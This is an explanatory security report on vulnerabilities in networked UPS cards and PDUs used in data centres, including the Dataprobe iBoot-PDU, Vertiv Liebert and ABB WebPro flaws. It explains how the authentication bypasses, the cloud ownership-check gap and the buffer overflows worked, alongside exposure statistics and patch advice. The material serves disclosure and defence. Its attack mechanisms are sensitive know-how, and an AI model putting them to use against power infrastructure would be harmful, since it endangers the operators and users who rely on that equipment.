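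Such totals depend heavily on how the researcher searches. *427 or 4 Devices?*, published in 2026 by the security company Flare, examined this problem for British industrial equipment. Queries based on the devices' self-descriptions and on their actual identities gave counts that differed about a hundredfold. Using one consistent method on three search platforms, Flare excluded 466 hosts that were not what they appeared to be, leaving 564. It regards even that figure as a minimum because it covers only addresses that responded within one month.

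No one appears to have published a newer internet-wide count of UPS cards or PDUs. The Censys figure is more than five years old. The CISA warning and several well-publicised flaws have since given owners reason to disconnect equipment, but other owners will have connected new equipment. The present number could be well above or below 2,617.

### One hop from the internet

The most recent large study looked from inside data centres instead. Claroty (2026) announced on 29 July that it had analysed more than 750,000 devices at "the world's biggest data center facilities". The full results, in Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, include 174,577 pieces of data-centre infrastructure, a category that covers power, cooling, building management and physical systems such as fire protection. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that monitor or control physical equipment.)

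Claroty counted 993 of these devices directly exposed to the internet, which is 0.57% of the infrastructure devices, although the report prints the share as 0.4%. Many more were "one hop" away, Claroty's term for devices that aren't exposed themselves but communicate with another system that has a risky connection to the internet. For example, a PDU might report to a management server that contacts an outside service. An attacker who took over the server could then try to reach the PDU.

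| Equipment | Devices studied | Directly exposed | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDUs | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41.1%) |
| Heating, ventilation and cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (32.6%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (19.5%) |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (13.8%) |
| UPSs | 16,057 | 86 | No figure published |
| All infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18.4%) |

PDUs had the highest one-hop share of any group that Claroty reported, possibly because they commonly report to central management software. The study counts the PDUs and not the systems in between, so a single badly connected server could account for hundreds of them. If so, securing a fairly small number of servers might remove much of the risk to the 2,668 PDUs that are one hop away.

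Claroty mapped which systems communicate with each other but did not test whether an intruder could get from one to the next, so the 41% is not the share of PDUs that an attacker could switch off. An attacker would first have to take over the system in the middle. Claroty's definition includes systems that only make outgoing connections, and making an outgoing connection doesn't normally let a stranger connect to the machine. The attacker would need to compromise the service at the other end, get malicious software running on the machine, or find some other way in. Even then, the PDU's own login may block the attacker.

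Claroty found that 86% of the UPSs used insecure protocols, mostly Modbus. Modbus normally has no login, so anyone who can reach the service can send the device commands. Claroty gives the example of changing the power thresholds on a PDU. The possible damage depends on the model, since a manufacturer can use Modbus only to report readings or also to control the output.

Known flaws were a smaller problem. About 23% of the UPSs ran outdated firmware, but only 101 of them, or 0.6%, had a vulnerability that attackers are known to have exploited somewhere. That low share is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder with a default password or an open Modbus service doesn't need a software flaw.

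How far the results apply also depends on which data centres Claroty studied. It describes them only as some of the largest in the world and doesn't say how many there were or how it chose them. Large operators probably have better-run networks than a small firm with one UPS, so the share of devices directly exposed could well be higher elsewhere. Claroty's advice to map attack paths, divide up networks and monitor for intruders is sensible, but it closely matches the software the company sells for finding and protecting this kind of equipment.

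The publicity slightly overstated the main result. Claroty's press release mentions 750,000 devices and then says that nearly one in five is one hop away. Tarre (2026), in *One in five data centre assets one hop from hackers*, repeated the two figures together. The one-in-five figure (18%) comes only from the 174,577 infrastructure devices, whereas the 750,000 total also includes 289,010 pieces of ordinary IT equipment.

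Claroty's report also repeats a claim about UPSs made by attackers. In April 2026 the threat-intelligence company Vecert reported that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked the French data centre STOR and Alpha Technologies, a supplier of backup power systems. The group claimed access to 120,000 UPSs on 6,000 networks, more than seven times as many UPSs as Claroty had in its sample. Claroty called the breach significant and reproduced images of the group's alleged access to control screens that show the status and location of equipment. A supplier's remote monitoring service could in principle reach that many customers, but the figure of 120,000 comes only from the group, and access to a UPS's status doesn't necessarily include the ability to turn it off.

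## Dataprobe's iBoot PDU: cloud access and leftover code (2022 and 2023)

In September 2022, Claroty published research on Dataprobe's iBoot-PDU, a switched PDU. The researchers had found a forgotten web page that let anyone install code on the PDU, and a gap in Dataprobe's cloud service that let them reach PDUs behind firewalls. Owners who had taken their PDUs off the internet, as CISA advises, therefore could not rely on a firewall to keep strangers out. Dataprobe fixed both flaws. Less than a year later, another security company, Trellix, found a new way past the PDU's login.

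### What owners use the iBoot-PDU for

The iBoot-PDU is a small device. Dataprobe's *iBoot-PDU*, the product page for the international eight-outlet version, lists a width of 11 inches and a total current of 10 or 20 amps. At 240 volts, the 20-amp version can carry 4.8 kilowatts, enough for several ordinary servers. The North American models run at 115 volts and carry at most 2.3 kilowatts.

The iBoot PDU is mainly used to restart equipment remotely. Its AutoPing feature checks whether a machine on the network still responds and can restart it automatically if it doesn't. Dataprobe's chief executive, David Weiss, said in The Record's *CISA, Claroty highlight severe vulnerabilities in popular power distribution unit product* that the product had been in service since 2016. He said that customers had deployed thousands of them for tasks such as digital signage, telecommunications and managing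 remote sites, and that other manufacturers built the technology into their own products. Many of these places are unstaffed, so the owner needs a way to reach the PDU from outside.

### The forgotten update page

The iBoot-PDU runs Linux and a web server. Its web pages are written in PHP, so each page is a small program that the server runs. Claroty's researchers had a copy of the firmware, so they could list every page and look for ones that opened without a login. One was an old page that they think Dataprobe had used internally to test firmware.

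When someone called this page, it downloaded a new set of web pages from a private Dataprobe repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and overwrote the ones on the PDU. The caller supplied the branch of the code to fetch and an access token, which works like a password for the repository. The page put both into the download address without checking them, so a caller could supply text that changed which repository the address pointed to.

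The researchers had no token for Dataprobe's repository, and GitHub had stopped accepting tokens sent in this way, so the page no longer worked even for Dataprobe. (Claroty assumes this is why the page had fallen out of use.) But anyone can download from a public repository without a token. The researchers bypassed the page's token requirement and directed the PDU to a public repository, and the PDU installed the code from it. Because the new pages were programs, the researchers could now run commands on the PDU without logging in.

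Dataprobe could have prevented this by deleting the page before it shipped the product, or by putting it behind the login. A signature check on the downloaded code would also have worked, as it would have for the Smart-UPS firmware in TLStorm. Both devices accepted new code based on where it seemed to come from, and an attacker could change the source.

### NAT and the cloud connection

On its own, the update page endangered only PDUs an attacker could already reach. Censys's count implies that roughly 800 Dataprobe devices were open to the internet in 2021. Many others were behind routers that use network address translation (NAT).

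NAT lets many devices share one public internet address. Each device has a private address that works only inside the building. When a device opens a connection to the outside, the router substitutes the public address for the private one and records which device started the connection, so it can pass the replies back. The router normally drops connection attempts from strangers because they match nothing in its records. Engineers introduced NAT because public addresses were running short, but many owners now rely on this side effect for protection.

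An owner who wanted to reach a PDU behind NAT could set up port forwarding, which makes the router pass incoming connections to the PDU but usually exposes it to everyone else too. Dataprobe's *Simplify Remote Power Management with iBoot Cloud Service* (2014) announced an alternative and told customers they no longer needed to be concerned with port forwarding. The service first supported an older product, the iBoot-G2, and later the iBoot-PDU as well.

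The router has a record of the PDU's outgoing connection to the cloud service, so it lets through any traffic that comes back on that connection. It can't distinguish the owner's commands from a stranger's, since both arrive from Dataprobe's servers. The protection that NAT seemed to give depends entirely on whether Dataprobe's service restricts access to authorized users.

### A login without an ownership check

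In 2022, Dataprobe's cloud service did not check whether a PDU belonged to the customer asking for its management page. The service numbered devices in sequence as their owners registered them. When a logged-in customer requested a PDU by number, the service created a temporary web address that displayed the management page. The address began with eight random characters, which made it very hard to guess, but any logged-in customer could get it from the service by requesting that PDU's number.

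Dataprobe's cloud service checked who a user was (authentication) but not what that user was allowed to do (authorisation). A stronger login would not have helped, because the attacker could use a genuine account. Dataprobe's *Protect Your Remote Systems Access with Two-Factor Authentication* now advertises mandatory two-factor authentication for the cloud service, which helps against stolen passwords but does not fix a missing ownership check.

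The sequential numbers made the flaw much easier to use, since an attacker could count upwards to find other customers' PDUs. Random numbers would have made them hard to find, although the check would still have been missing. The highest number in use would have indicated how many devices had ever registered. Claroty did not publish that figure, but its researcher Uri Katz told The Record that the number of vulnerable devices was probably much higher than the Censys count, which excluded devices that connected only through the cloud.

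An attacker who reached a PDU's web server still needed to get past the PDU's own login to control it. However, the forgotten update page was on the same server and needed no login. With both flaws, an attacker could install code on cloud-connected PDUs whose owners had never opened a port to the internet. Claroty said its researchers had gained this ability, but it did not report taking over customers' PDUs or switching off their equipment.

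### From the web server to the outlets

The iBoot-PDU's Linux computer controls the relays directly, so an attacker's program running on it can switch the outlets. This is more direct than TLStorm, where Armis had to replace the firmware of the UPS's controller to control the inverter. But it gives an attacker less control, because a relay can only connect or disconnect an outlet and cannot alter the voltage or the waveform.

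The dual-cord iBoot-PDU feeds outlets 1 to 4 from one cord and outlets 5 to 8 from the other. A server with one power supply plugged into each group would keep running if either feed failed. It would still be vulnerable to this attack, because someone who controlled the PDU's computer could switch off both groups. Two separate PDUs would be safer, especially if they were different models.

Claroty expected that an attacker would probably start by using the PDU as a foothold into the internal network. An intruder who wants to steal data or demand a ransom has little reason to start by cutting the power, which would draw attention to the PDU.

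### The seven flaws of 2022

Claroty reported seven flaws in all. CISA's *Dataprobe iBoot-PDU (Update A)* (2023) gives each one a CVE number and a score.

| Type | CVE | What an attacker could do | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | CVE-2022-3183 | Run operating-system commands through a function that did not check its input | 9.8 |
| Running code | CVE-2022-3184 | Write files to the web server through the old page | 9.8 |
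| Cloud access | CVE-2022-3186 | Open the management page of another customer's device | 8.6 |
| Leaking information | CVE-2022-3185 | Read sensitive data about the device | 5.3 |
| Leaking information | CVE-2022-3187 | Read which outlets were on or off | 5.3 |
| Leaking information | CVE-2022-3188 | Download a history of users' recent actions | 5.3 |
| Misdirected requests | CVE-2022-3189 | Make the PDU send a request to a machine of the attacker's choice | 5.3 |

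The four flaws that scored 5.3 would help an attacker plan, though none would let anyone switch an outlet. The history file, for instance, includes particular users' latest actions, so it might show when an administrator is usually at work.

The cause of CVE-2022-3187 is also relevant to Trellix's later findings. Some pages checked only that the PDU had a working connection to its database of users and settings, not whether the person making the request was a valid user.

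### Five more flaws in May 2023

CISA (2023) released an updated advisory on 4 May. It added five flaws and credited all twelve to Katz.

Two of the new flaws were in the way the PDU handled passwords. The weak-credentials flaw (CVE-2022-46738, scored 7.2) let an attacker read the PDU's MAC address over SNMP and then log in as the administrator. A MAC address is a hardware number that identifies a device on its local network. Dataprobe's *New iBoot Updates Revealed* lists "MAC-based security passwords" as a feature, which explains how the address could be enough to log in. A password based on the MAC address isn't secret, because devices constantly send their MAC addresses to others on the local network, though it does avoid the problem of every unit sharing one factory password. Owners who had changed the password were probably safe from this flaw.

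In the other password flaw (CVE-2022-4945, scored 6.5), the PDU kept the owner's cloud username and password in a readable file. Anyone who took over one PDU could use these credentials to log in to the cloud service as the owner and reach the owner's other devices. The ownership check that was missing in 2022 would not stop this, because the devices do belong to that account. Two-factor authentication could help.

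Two more flaws let attackers bypass the normal login. The protocol for finding and setting up new PDUs on a network also accepted configuration changes (CVE-2022-47320, scored 8.1). A separate protocol, which Dataprobe uses to send control commands, mishandled unknown usernames, so a login under a non-existent name could succeed (CVE-2022-47311, scored 8.5). The 8.5 is based on the assumption that the attacker already has an ordinary user's account, which is hard to reconcile with CISA's description of the flaw. Without that assumption, the score would be 9.3.

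The fifth flaw was a buffer overflow (CVE-2022-46658, scored 6.5), which could crash the PDU or perhaps let an attacker run code.

CISA's updated advisory could have misled owners about whether they were safe. The original version, which AusCERT's *ESB 2022.4663* (2022) reprints, gave 1.42.06162022 as the firmware with the fixes. The update changed this to 1.43.03312023 but still listed only versions before 1.42.06162022 as affected. An owner who had installed the 2022 fix might reasonably conclude that the five new flaws didn't apply. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2023) has the same cutoff in its record for CVE-2022-47320, so automatic scanners that use such records could make the same mistake.

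### Trellix's five flaws of August 2023

On 12 August 2023, Sam Quinn and Jesse Chick of Trellix presented five further iBoot-PDU flaws at DEF CON, a hacking conference. They also presented four flaws in PowerPanel Enterprise, CyberPower's software for managing data-centre equipment. Trellix's *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* lists the flaws' severity scores.

| CVE | Type | What an attacker could do | CVSS score |
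|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-3259 | Authentication bypass | Gain administrator rights without a password | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-3260 | Command injection | Run code on the PDU after logging in | 7.2 |
| CVE-2023-3261 | Buffer overflow | Disrupt the PDU's service | 7.5 |
| CVE-2023-3262 | Hard-coded credentials | Use credentials built into the product | 6.7 |
| CVE-2023-3263 | Authentication bypass | Obtain a valid access token and read the state of the relays | 7.5 |

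The worst of them, CVE-2023-3259, let an attacker bypass the PDU's identity check by changing a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser stores and returns to a website with each request. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-3259 Detail* (2023), the cookie included a network address, and an attacker who changed it could make the PDU connect to the attacker's own database and gain administrator rights.

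According to NIST's entry, the attacker could then change user accounts, export confidential information and manipulate "power levels". The PDU works by opening and closing relays, so manipulating power levels can't mean much more than turning outlets on and off.

The bypass also made CVE-2023-3260 more serious than its score of 7.2 suggests. Exploiting that flaw requires a login, but an attacker who had used the bypass would already have administrator rights. Together, the two flaws let someone without a password run their own code on the PDU, as Claroty had done by a different route in 2022.

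CVE-2023-3263 was a second way to bypass the login, in the interface other programs use to communicate with the PDU. NIST's *CVE-2023-3263 Detail* attributes it to how the PDU handled special characters in usernames and passwords. The page mentions that an attacker could read information, but does not mention switching outlets.

Dataprobe fixed all five flaws in version 1.44.08042023. The last eight digits of its version numbers appear to be dates, which would put this release on 4 August, eight days before the talk.

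### Why flaws kept appearing

Researchers had disclosed 17 flaws in the iBoot PDU in less than eleven months. The version CISA recommended in May 2023 was among those Trellix found vulnerable in August, so an owner who had installed every update on time would still have had a PDU with a flaw rated 9.8.

Trellix did not report that any of the flaws Claroty found had come back, so its findings don't mean that Dataprobe's fixes failed. But some of the new flaws closely resemble the old ones. Both sets include a function that passed unchecked input to the operating system. The update page of 2022 let a caller influence where the PDU fetched its code, and the cookie of 2023 let a caller choose where the PDU looked for its database. Some pages in 2022 had also treated a working database connection as proof of a valid user. Dataprobe fixed the individual bugs that researchers reported, but removing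 the rest would require searching the whole program for places where it relies on unchecked information from the caller.

NIST says the 2023 bypass affects version 1.43 "or earlier". If that includes the firmware Claroty studied, then its specialists examined the PDU's web server and found a dozen flaws, but missed or did not report one of the worst. One clean security review is therefore fairly weak evidence that a device is safe.

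The count of 17 also reflects how much attention the product received. The Censys count had drawn Claroty to it, and Claroty's findings would have made it an obvious next target. Chick said in IT Brew's *Data center products like power management systems can be ticking time bombs* (2023) that there "hasn't been much of a spotlight on this class of products". A rival PDU with no published flaws may be better made, or nobody may have examined it, so I would not choose between PDUs by counting their CVEs.

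*Don't bother patching*, by the security company Midnight Blue, draws a more radical conclusion from this kind of pattern: owners of such devices should focus on making them unreachable, since fixing individual flaws leaves so many others. In November 2026 the company reported finding several ways to run code without a login on a Danfoss refrigeration controller, in less than an hour of casual inspection.

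Keeping an iBoot-PDU unreachable from the internet would have protected its owner from outside attackers throughout, including in the months before anyone had found the 2023 bypass. But PDUs whose owners had moved to the cloud service to avoid exposing them were still reachable. Trellix recommended turning off cloud access as an extra precaution, which leaves a VPN as the obvious way to connect from outside. Patching was still worthwhile, because once Claroty had published its method, anyone who could reach an unpatched PDU had most of what they needed to attack it.

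### Dataprobe's response and the product today

Weiss told The Record in 2022 that there was "nothing in the Claroty report that we dispute". He said that Dataprobe had patched some of the flaws and that customers could deal with others by configuring the PDU properly and turning off features they didn't need. Some were "inherent in the open source components used in the product", and the company's engineers were still working on a response to others. He did not say which flaws he meant in each case. Claroty, however, said version 1.42.06162022 adequately addressed all seven.

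The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to an owner who needs to know whether installing the update is enough. The comment about open-source components can't explain the two failures that Claroty combined, which were in Dataprobe's own update page and cloud service. Disabling unused features is reasonable advice, and both Dataprobe and CISA's advisory singled out SNMP, the protocol behind the later weak-credentials flaw. But turning off unused features would not have helped an owner who managed the PDU through its web pages, as most would.

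Trellix praised Dataprobe for its willingness to work with the researchers and its quick fixes. Judging by the version numbers, the first fix was probably ready in June 2022, about three months before the flaws became public.

Dataprobe still sells the iBoot-PDU, marketing it for data centres, IT closets and remote installations, and includes the cloud service free of charge. The current firmware is version 2.01.10072025, apparently from October 2025, so owners should install that instead of the 2022 or 2023 fixes. They usually do this through the PDU's own web page, which takes about eight minutes, followed by a reboot. As with the Smart-UPS, someone has to decide to install the update, and a PDU behind a digital sign is easy to forget.

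There is no public evidence that attackers have used any of the 17 flaws. CISA said in its advisory that it knew of no public exploits for the flaws Claroty found, and Trellix found no malicious use of the flaws it discovered. According to GCVE, CISA recorded no exploitation of the 2023 bypass in October 2024, although it judged that an attacker could automate the attack. GCVE also includes a November 2026 forecast that gives CVE-2022-47320 about a 0.5% chance of being exploited in the following 30 days. These assessments can only take account of attacks that someone noticed.

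### Could these flaws shut down a data centre?

Trellix made much larger claims than Claroty. It wrote that an attacker could disrupt "dozens of compromised data centers" for days with the "flip of a switch". Computer Weekly's *Datacentre management vulnerabilities leave public clouds at risk* went further and said the flaws in the two products could have caused global disruption on an almost unprecedented scale. The article also says iBoot-PDUs tend to be in smaller and mid-market data centres, or at small and medium-sized businesses that run their own servers.

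The researchers showed that they could get past the login and take control of the PDU. Quinn told CyberScoop, in *Data centers at risk due to flaws in power management software*, that an attacker who had entered the CyberPower software could move on to the PDUs and switch their power on and off. The article also says that the flaws allowed the researchers "to turn off the power for a company's server space", but Trellix's own account describes research and a demonstration, with no victim.

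Nobody demonstrated the shutdown of a whole data centre, and these flaws alone are unlikely to cause one because each iBoot-PDU supplies relatively little power. A data centre whose computers draw one megawatt, small by current standards, would need more than 200 of the largest iBoot-PDUs. An attacker would have to reach nearly all of them, and servers with a second feed from another kind of PDU would stay on. Dataprobe spoke of "thousands" of units in service across all uses. Even 10,000 units, all fully loaded, would supply only 48 megawatts, less than a single large data centre can use. One iBoot-PDU also could not power a modern rack of AI accelerators, which can draw over 100 kilowatts.

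However, a router or network switch may draw very little power and still connect everything else at a site. Restarting this equipment is one of the main reasons to buy an iBoot-PDU, so an attacker who controlled one well-placed unit might take a small data centre offline while most of its servers kept running. That would depend on the site's wiring and whether it has a second router with a separate power supply.

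Trellix's claim is more plausible for management software, which may control many PDUs at once, than for the iBoot-PDU. Whether malware could spread from a PDU to the rest of a data centre depends on how the operator has arranged the network. Chick told IT Brew that PDUs usually have their own VLAN, a section of the network that is kept separate but shares the same cables and switches. In that case an attacker could probably only cut power or cooling to racks. He added that this was "almost 100% dictated" by how the administrators had set things up. An intruder moving from the PDU to other machines may therefore be a greater risk for a small business with one iBoot-PDU and no VLAN for it than for a large data centre.

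Trellix also said that manipulating the power could damage the hardware, but it gave no example involving the iBoot-PDU. A sudden loss of power can corrupt files and sometimes causes an old disk or power supply to fail, but this is much less severe than what Armis demonstrated on the Smart-UPS. Trellix also quoted the Uptime Institute's finding that a quarter of outages cost more than $1 million, but that figure covers data-centre outages in general. Losing eight outlets would usually cost far less.

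## Vertiv and ABB network cards: flaws published in 2025 and 2026

After studying the iBoot-PDU, Claroty turned to network management cards for UPSs, which can control much larger loads. CISA's advisory *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (20 May 2025) describes two flaws that Claroty's Vera Mens found in Vertiv cards. One let attackers use protected functions without logging in, and the other let them corrupt the card's memory. Claroty explained both in detail in June 2026. By then, ABB had published three flaws that it had found itself in the card for its PowerValue UPSs.

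The worst flaw in each maker's cards let someone who could reach the web page bypass the login. Claroty published a test of its attack, but ABB published only a description.

### A word anywhere in the request (CVE-2025-46412)

A web server must accept login requests from users who haven't logged in yet, so it needs a way to tell public requests from protected ones. Vertiv's server treated a request as public if a particular word appeared anywhere in it.

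Claroty illustrates the problem with an imaginary server that has two functions. Anyone may use the login function, but only a logged-in user may reset the administrator's password. The server lets a request through if it contains the word "login" or comes from someone who has already logged in. It then searches the request for the name of a function to run.

A request that contains the names of both the login and password reset functions passes the permission check because it includes "login". The server then runs whichever function it looks for first. Running the login function is harmless, but running the password reset lets someone who hasn't logged in reset the password.

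The safe and unsafe versions of this example differ only in the order of two checks, so a programmer could easily introduce the flaw while tidying the code. A safer design would identify the requested function once, from a fixed part of the request, and use that result both to check permission and to choose what to run.

On the real cards, the confusion gave access to several protected functions, including configuration uploads and firmware upgrades. Claroty withheld the actual code and addresses.

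The rest of the program seemed fairly carefully written. The researchers found no weak password-recovery feature, the memory handling seemed solid at first, and the server restricted the names of uploaded files. They were reading the RDU101's firmware, which Vertiv offers online, and running parts of it on a Raspberry Pi. They chose not to adapt the program that handles most of the card's internal work, so the web pages came back empty. The login check still ran, but they needed a real card to confirm the result.

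### The test on a second-hand card

The real card was the second-hand IS-UNITY-DP that Claroty had powered from a bench supply. The factory password did not work, presumably because a previous owner had changed it, so the researchers had to use the flaw to get in.

The researchers prepared a configuration file with a new password and sent it to the card without logging in. The card refused it, which shows that the card normally protected this function. They then sent the file again using the flaw, and the card accepted it. The new password let them log in to the web page.

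This is strong evidence for the bypass on the IS-UNITY-DP. For the RDU101, Claroty mainly describes an analysis of the program, but it also says that both flaws were reproduced on the latest firmware for both cards. Vertiv's decision to fix both products supports that claim.

The card lets an administrator import a password but not export one, so the researchers replaced the old password without learning it. After a real attack, the rightful administrator would be unable to log in. The failed login would be an obvious warning, but it might come too late if nobody logs in to the card for months.

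### Whether anyone switched off a UPS

Claroty writes that its researchers "were able to shut off connected devices and change configurations". They demonstrated the configuration change, but their bench test had no UPS and no connected equipment to shut off. Claroty says its budget did not cover a UPS, and it describes no test with a load attached.

The statement probably means that the researchers had reached an interface from which an administrator can order "output OFF". If so, they inferred that they could cut the power. That is a good inference, since one of the card's functions is to pass such commands to the UPS, but a test would have shown whether a particular UPS accepted the command and whether it imposed a delay or another safeguard.

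Claroty also claims that the bypass could affect an entire data centre, but this depends on more assumptions. One card can manage several UPSs, but at a site with two independent feeds, the attacker would have to reach cards on both feeds. Claroty's exposure study found few UPSs directly on the internet.

### An unchecked copy (CVE-2025-41426)

The other Vertiv flaw is a stack-based buffer overflow. The stack is an area of memory that holds a running function's temporary data and its return address, where the processor continues when the function finishes.

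Vertiv's web server copied three pieces of text into a fixed-size buffer on the stack. It checked the length of two of them but not the third, and the copying function did no length check of its own. If the third piece was too long, it would run past the end of the buffer and could overwrite the return address.

Claroty published a server response indicating an overflow, and a screenshot from a debugger (a tool for watching and pausing a program as it runs) showing that the researchers could change the return address. Control of the return address usually lets an attacker decide which instructions the processor runs next, and Claroty noted a feature of the server that would make the remaining work easier. Claroty did not show its own program running on the card, so remote code execution is a well-founded inference from the control it did show.

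Claroty's introduction mentions "potentially code execution", while its summary says that the flaw "enables remote code execution". SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* went a little further and said that an attacker who combined the flaws could access "the targeted UPS and execute arbitrary code". The code would run on the network card, not on the controller for the UPS's power electronics.

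An attacker who only wanted to cut the power might gain little from running code, but doing so would help an intruder stay hidden or falsify readings.

The bypass also gave access to firmware upgrades, which might offer another way to run code if the card accepts altered firmware. Claroty does not say whether it tried this. It says it still had no way to run code after the login test, so the bypass alone is not evidence that altered firmware would work.

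CISA scored both flaws at 9.8, assuming that neither requires a login. Claroty says the overflow does require one, which the bypass can supply. The overflow alone would score 8.8 if an ordinary user could exploit it, or 7.2 if only an administrator could. The published 9.8 fits the two flaws used together. GCVE's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY Stack-based Buffer Overflow* (2025) repeats the 9.8 without mentioning the login requirement or the attack's two stages.

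This hardly changes what an owner should do, because the same update fixes both flaws. But even without the bypass, a factory password would be dangerous on an unpatched card, because an attacker could use it to log in and then exploit the overflow.

### ABB's one-character check

ABB's *WebPro SNMP Card PowerValue Multiple Vulnerabilities* (7 January 2026) covers three flaws. The most serious is CVE-2025-4676, a mistake in how the card recognised logged-in users.

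After a login, a web server normally gives the browser a long random value, which the browser returns with each later request. The value works as a temporary password, so the server has to check all of it. ABB's card used two such values, a session cookie and a token, but checked only the first character of each.

ABB does not give the length of these values. For example, a value of 32 hexadecimal characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, would have 16<sup>32</sup> possibilities, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If the card compares only the first character of each value, there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs, and a computer could try them all very quickly.

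The other two flaws affect the card's availability. CVE-2025-4675 is a faulty Modbus implementation that could stop the card's Modbus service until someone restarted the card by hand. In CVE-2025-4677, the card did not close idle connections to Modbus or to a second service, whose port number suggests it is Telnet, an unencrypted command line service. An attacker could keep opening connections until the card could accept no more.

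ABB scored the login flaw at 8.8 and the other two at 6.5 each. The lower scores are for effects on the card, and ABB does not say that either flaw would interrupt the UPS's output. If the card stopped working during a mains failure, though, servers that rely on it could miss the warning to shut down.

ABB classifies all three flaws as exploitable from the "adjacent network", which in CVSS means that the attacker must be on the same local network or a similarly limited one. Vertiv scored its flaws as exploitable from anywhere that can reach the card. However, ABB's advisory also says that an attacker could get in through a badly configured or compromised firewall, and nothing in its description of the flaws clearly rules out attacks on a card exposed to the internet. The "adjacent" label may therefore reflect where ABB expects owners to install the card. The login flaw would score 9.6 if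 it were labelled "network" and everything else stayed the same.

The 8.8 score is also based on the attack requiring some action by a user, although ABB's description mentions none. An administrator may have to be logged in for the guessed characters to match a genuine session.

ABB did not publish a demonstration, but its scoring data rates the exploit code for all three flaws as "functional", which suggests that its testers had made the attacks work. The advisory says that an attacker could take control of the card, but it does not report remote code execution or a test that turned off a UPS.

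ABB reserved the CVE number for the login flaw on 14 May 2025, almost eight months before it published the advisory. ABB's own staff found the flaws, so owners had no outside researcher's account to check the advisory against, but attackers also had much less information to use.

### How secondary reports changed the ABB flaws

CISA reissued ABB's advisory on 12 May 2026. In the text, which the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL reproduces, CISA calls the reissue a "verbatim republication" and disclaims responsibility for its technical accuracy. The new date therefore did not mean that anyone had found a new flaw or confirmed the old ones. The reissue also introduced an error by including 1.1.8.p, the version with the fixes, in its list of affected versions. An owner who read only that list might think the update didn't work.

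CISA (2026) listed the reissue in a bulletin with several other ABB advisories, including one for a stack overflow in AC500 V3 industrial controllers. The next day, Smarttech247 (2026) combined eight CVEs from several ABB products under one summary that included "stack buffer overflow RCE". None of the three flaws in ABB's advisory for the UPS card is a buffer overflow, but a reader of that summary could easily conclude that the card had a code-execution flaw.

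Aviatrix, a network-security vendor, published an even more misleading account. The company says that "an attacker exploited authentication flaws" in the card, moved through the network, stole data and disrupted operations, and estimates three days of downtime and a $50,000 loss. The same page lists "no public exploit" for every flaw and names no victim. The account appears to describe a hypothetical attack in the past tense and is not evidence of an intrusion.

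### Fixed versions and signs of use

| Card | Affected firmware | First fixed version named by the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv Liebert RDU101 | 1.9.0.0 and earlier | 1.9.1.2_0000001 |
| Vertiv Liebert IS-UNITY | 8.4.1.0 and earlier | 8.4.3.1_00160 |
| ABB WebPro SNMP Card PowerValue, including the UL version | 1.1.8.k and earlier | 1.1.8.p |

The advisories leave gaps between the affected and fixed version numbers. An owner whose version falls in a gap should still install the update, because the advisories do not list those versions as safe.

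Vertiv's release notes show that the IS-UNITY firmware had reached version 8.5.1.0 by April 2026. The card now uses only encrypted web connections by default, which protects passwords in transit but would not have stopped the bypass. Owners can install updates through the card's web page. ABB tells customers to contact its support team for guidance.

ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Vertiv UPS Network Cards* (2026) first recorded Claroty's research on 9 June 2026, more than a year after CISA's advisory. Claroty's delay in giving details left owners time to update, but anyone who had not done so was at greater risk once the details were public.

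There is no public report of an attack using any of these five flaws. CISA knew of no attacks on the Vertiv cards through these flaws in May 2025, and ABB had received no reports of attacks on its card by January 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46412* (2025) lists the Vertiv bypass as not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In November 2026, GCVE's record for the overflow included a forecast that the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days was about 0.8%.

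### Other UPS and PDU advisories

Schneider Electric, Eaton, Phoenix Contact and Legrand also published advisories on networked power equipment in 2025 and 2026. The table covers flaws in the equipment itself and leaves out software that runs on servers, such as Schneider Electric's PowerChute Serial Shutdown.

| Equipment | Published | What an attacker could do | Login needed? | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
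| Schneider Electric Galaxy VS, VL and VXL UPSs | May 2025 | Run code (CVE-2025-32433) | No | VS 6.123.0, VL 18.10.0, VXL 15.29.0 |
| Phoenix Contact QUINT4-UPS EIP | October 2025 | Switch off the output (CVE-2025-41703) | No | None listed |
| Eaton Rack PDU G4 | 2025 | Impersonate the server that supplies firmware (CVE-2025-48393) | Attacker must intercept an upgrade | 3.5.0 |
| Eaton Network M3 card | February 2026 | Impersonate the server that supplies firmware (CVE-2026-22613) | Attacker must intercept an upgrade | 2.3.3 |
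| Eaton Tripp Lite devices with PADM firmware | July 2026 | Gain full control of the device's computer (CVE-2026-22620, 22621 and 22622) | No | None |
| Legrand's Raritan and Server Technology PDUs | July 2026 | Copy or overwrite files without permission | Yes | Xerus 4.3.14 |

The Galaxy flaw received the maximum score of 10.0. It affects models that Schneider Electric describes as three-phase UPSs for data centres and other critical applications. The fault was in Erlang/OTP, a set of third-party software libraries that Schneider Electric had used for SSH, an encrypted command-line service, and it let an attacker run commands without logging in. Schneider Electric warned of effects on monitoring and "potential UPS operation", but did not describe a test in which power output failed.

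According to CISA's *Schneider Electric Galaxy VS, Galaxy VL, Galaxy VXL (Update A)*, owners have to get the fixed firmware through Schneider Electric's service staff. Until then, they can turn off SSH on the card or block it with a firewall. Attackers have used the same Erlang flaw against other products, but there is no public report of an attack on a Galaxy UPS.

Of the flaws in the table, Phoenix Contact's offers the most direct way to switch off a UPS. Anyone who could reach the UPS could turn off its output with a Modbus command, without corrupting memory or getting past a login. SC Media's *Almost half a dozen Phoenix Contact flaws patched* reports that this flaw remained after the company fixed four others. Phoenix Contact's *Security Advisory for QUINT4-UPS EIP* (2025) says that the device is for closed industrial networks and should sit behind a firewall. The model names suggest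 an output of 24 volts and at most 40 amps, or 960 watts, so this is equipment for a control cabinet, not a server hall.

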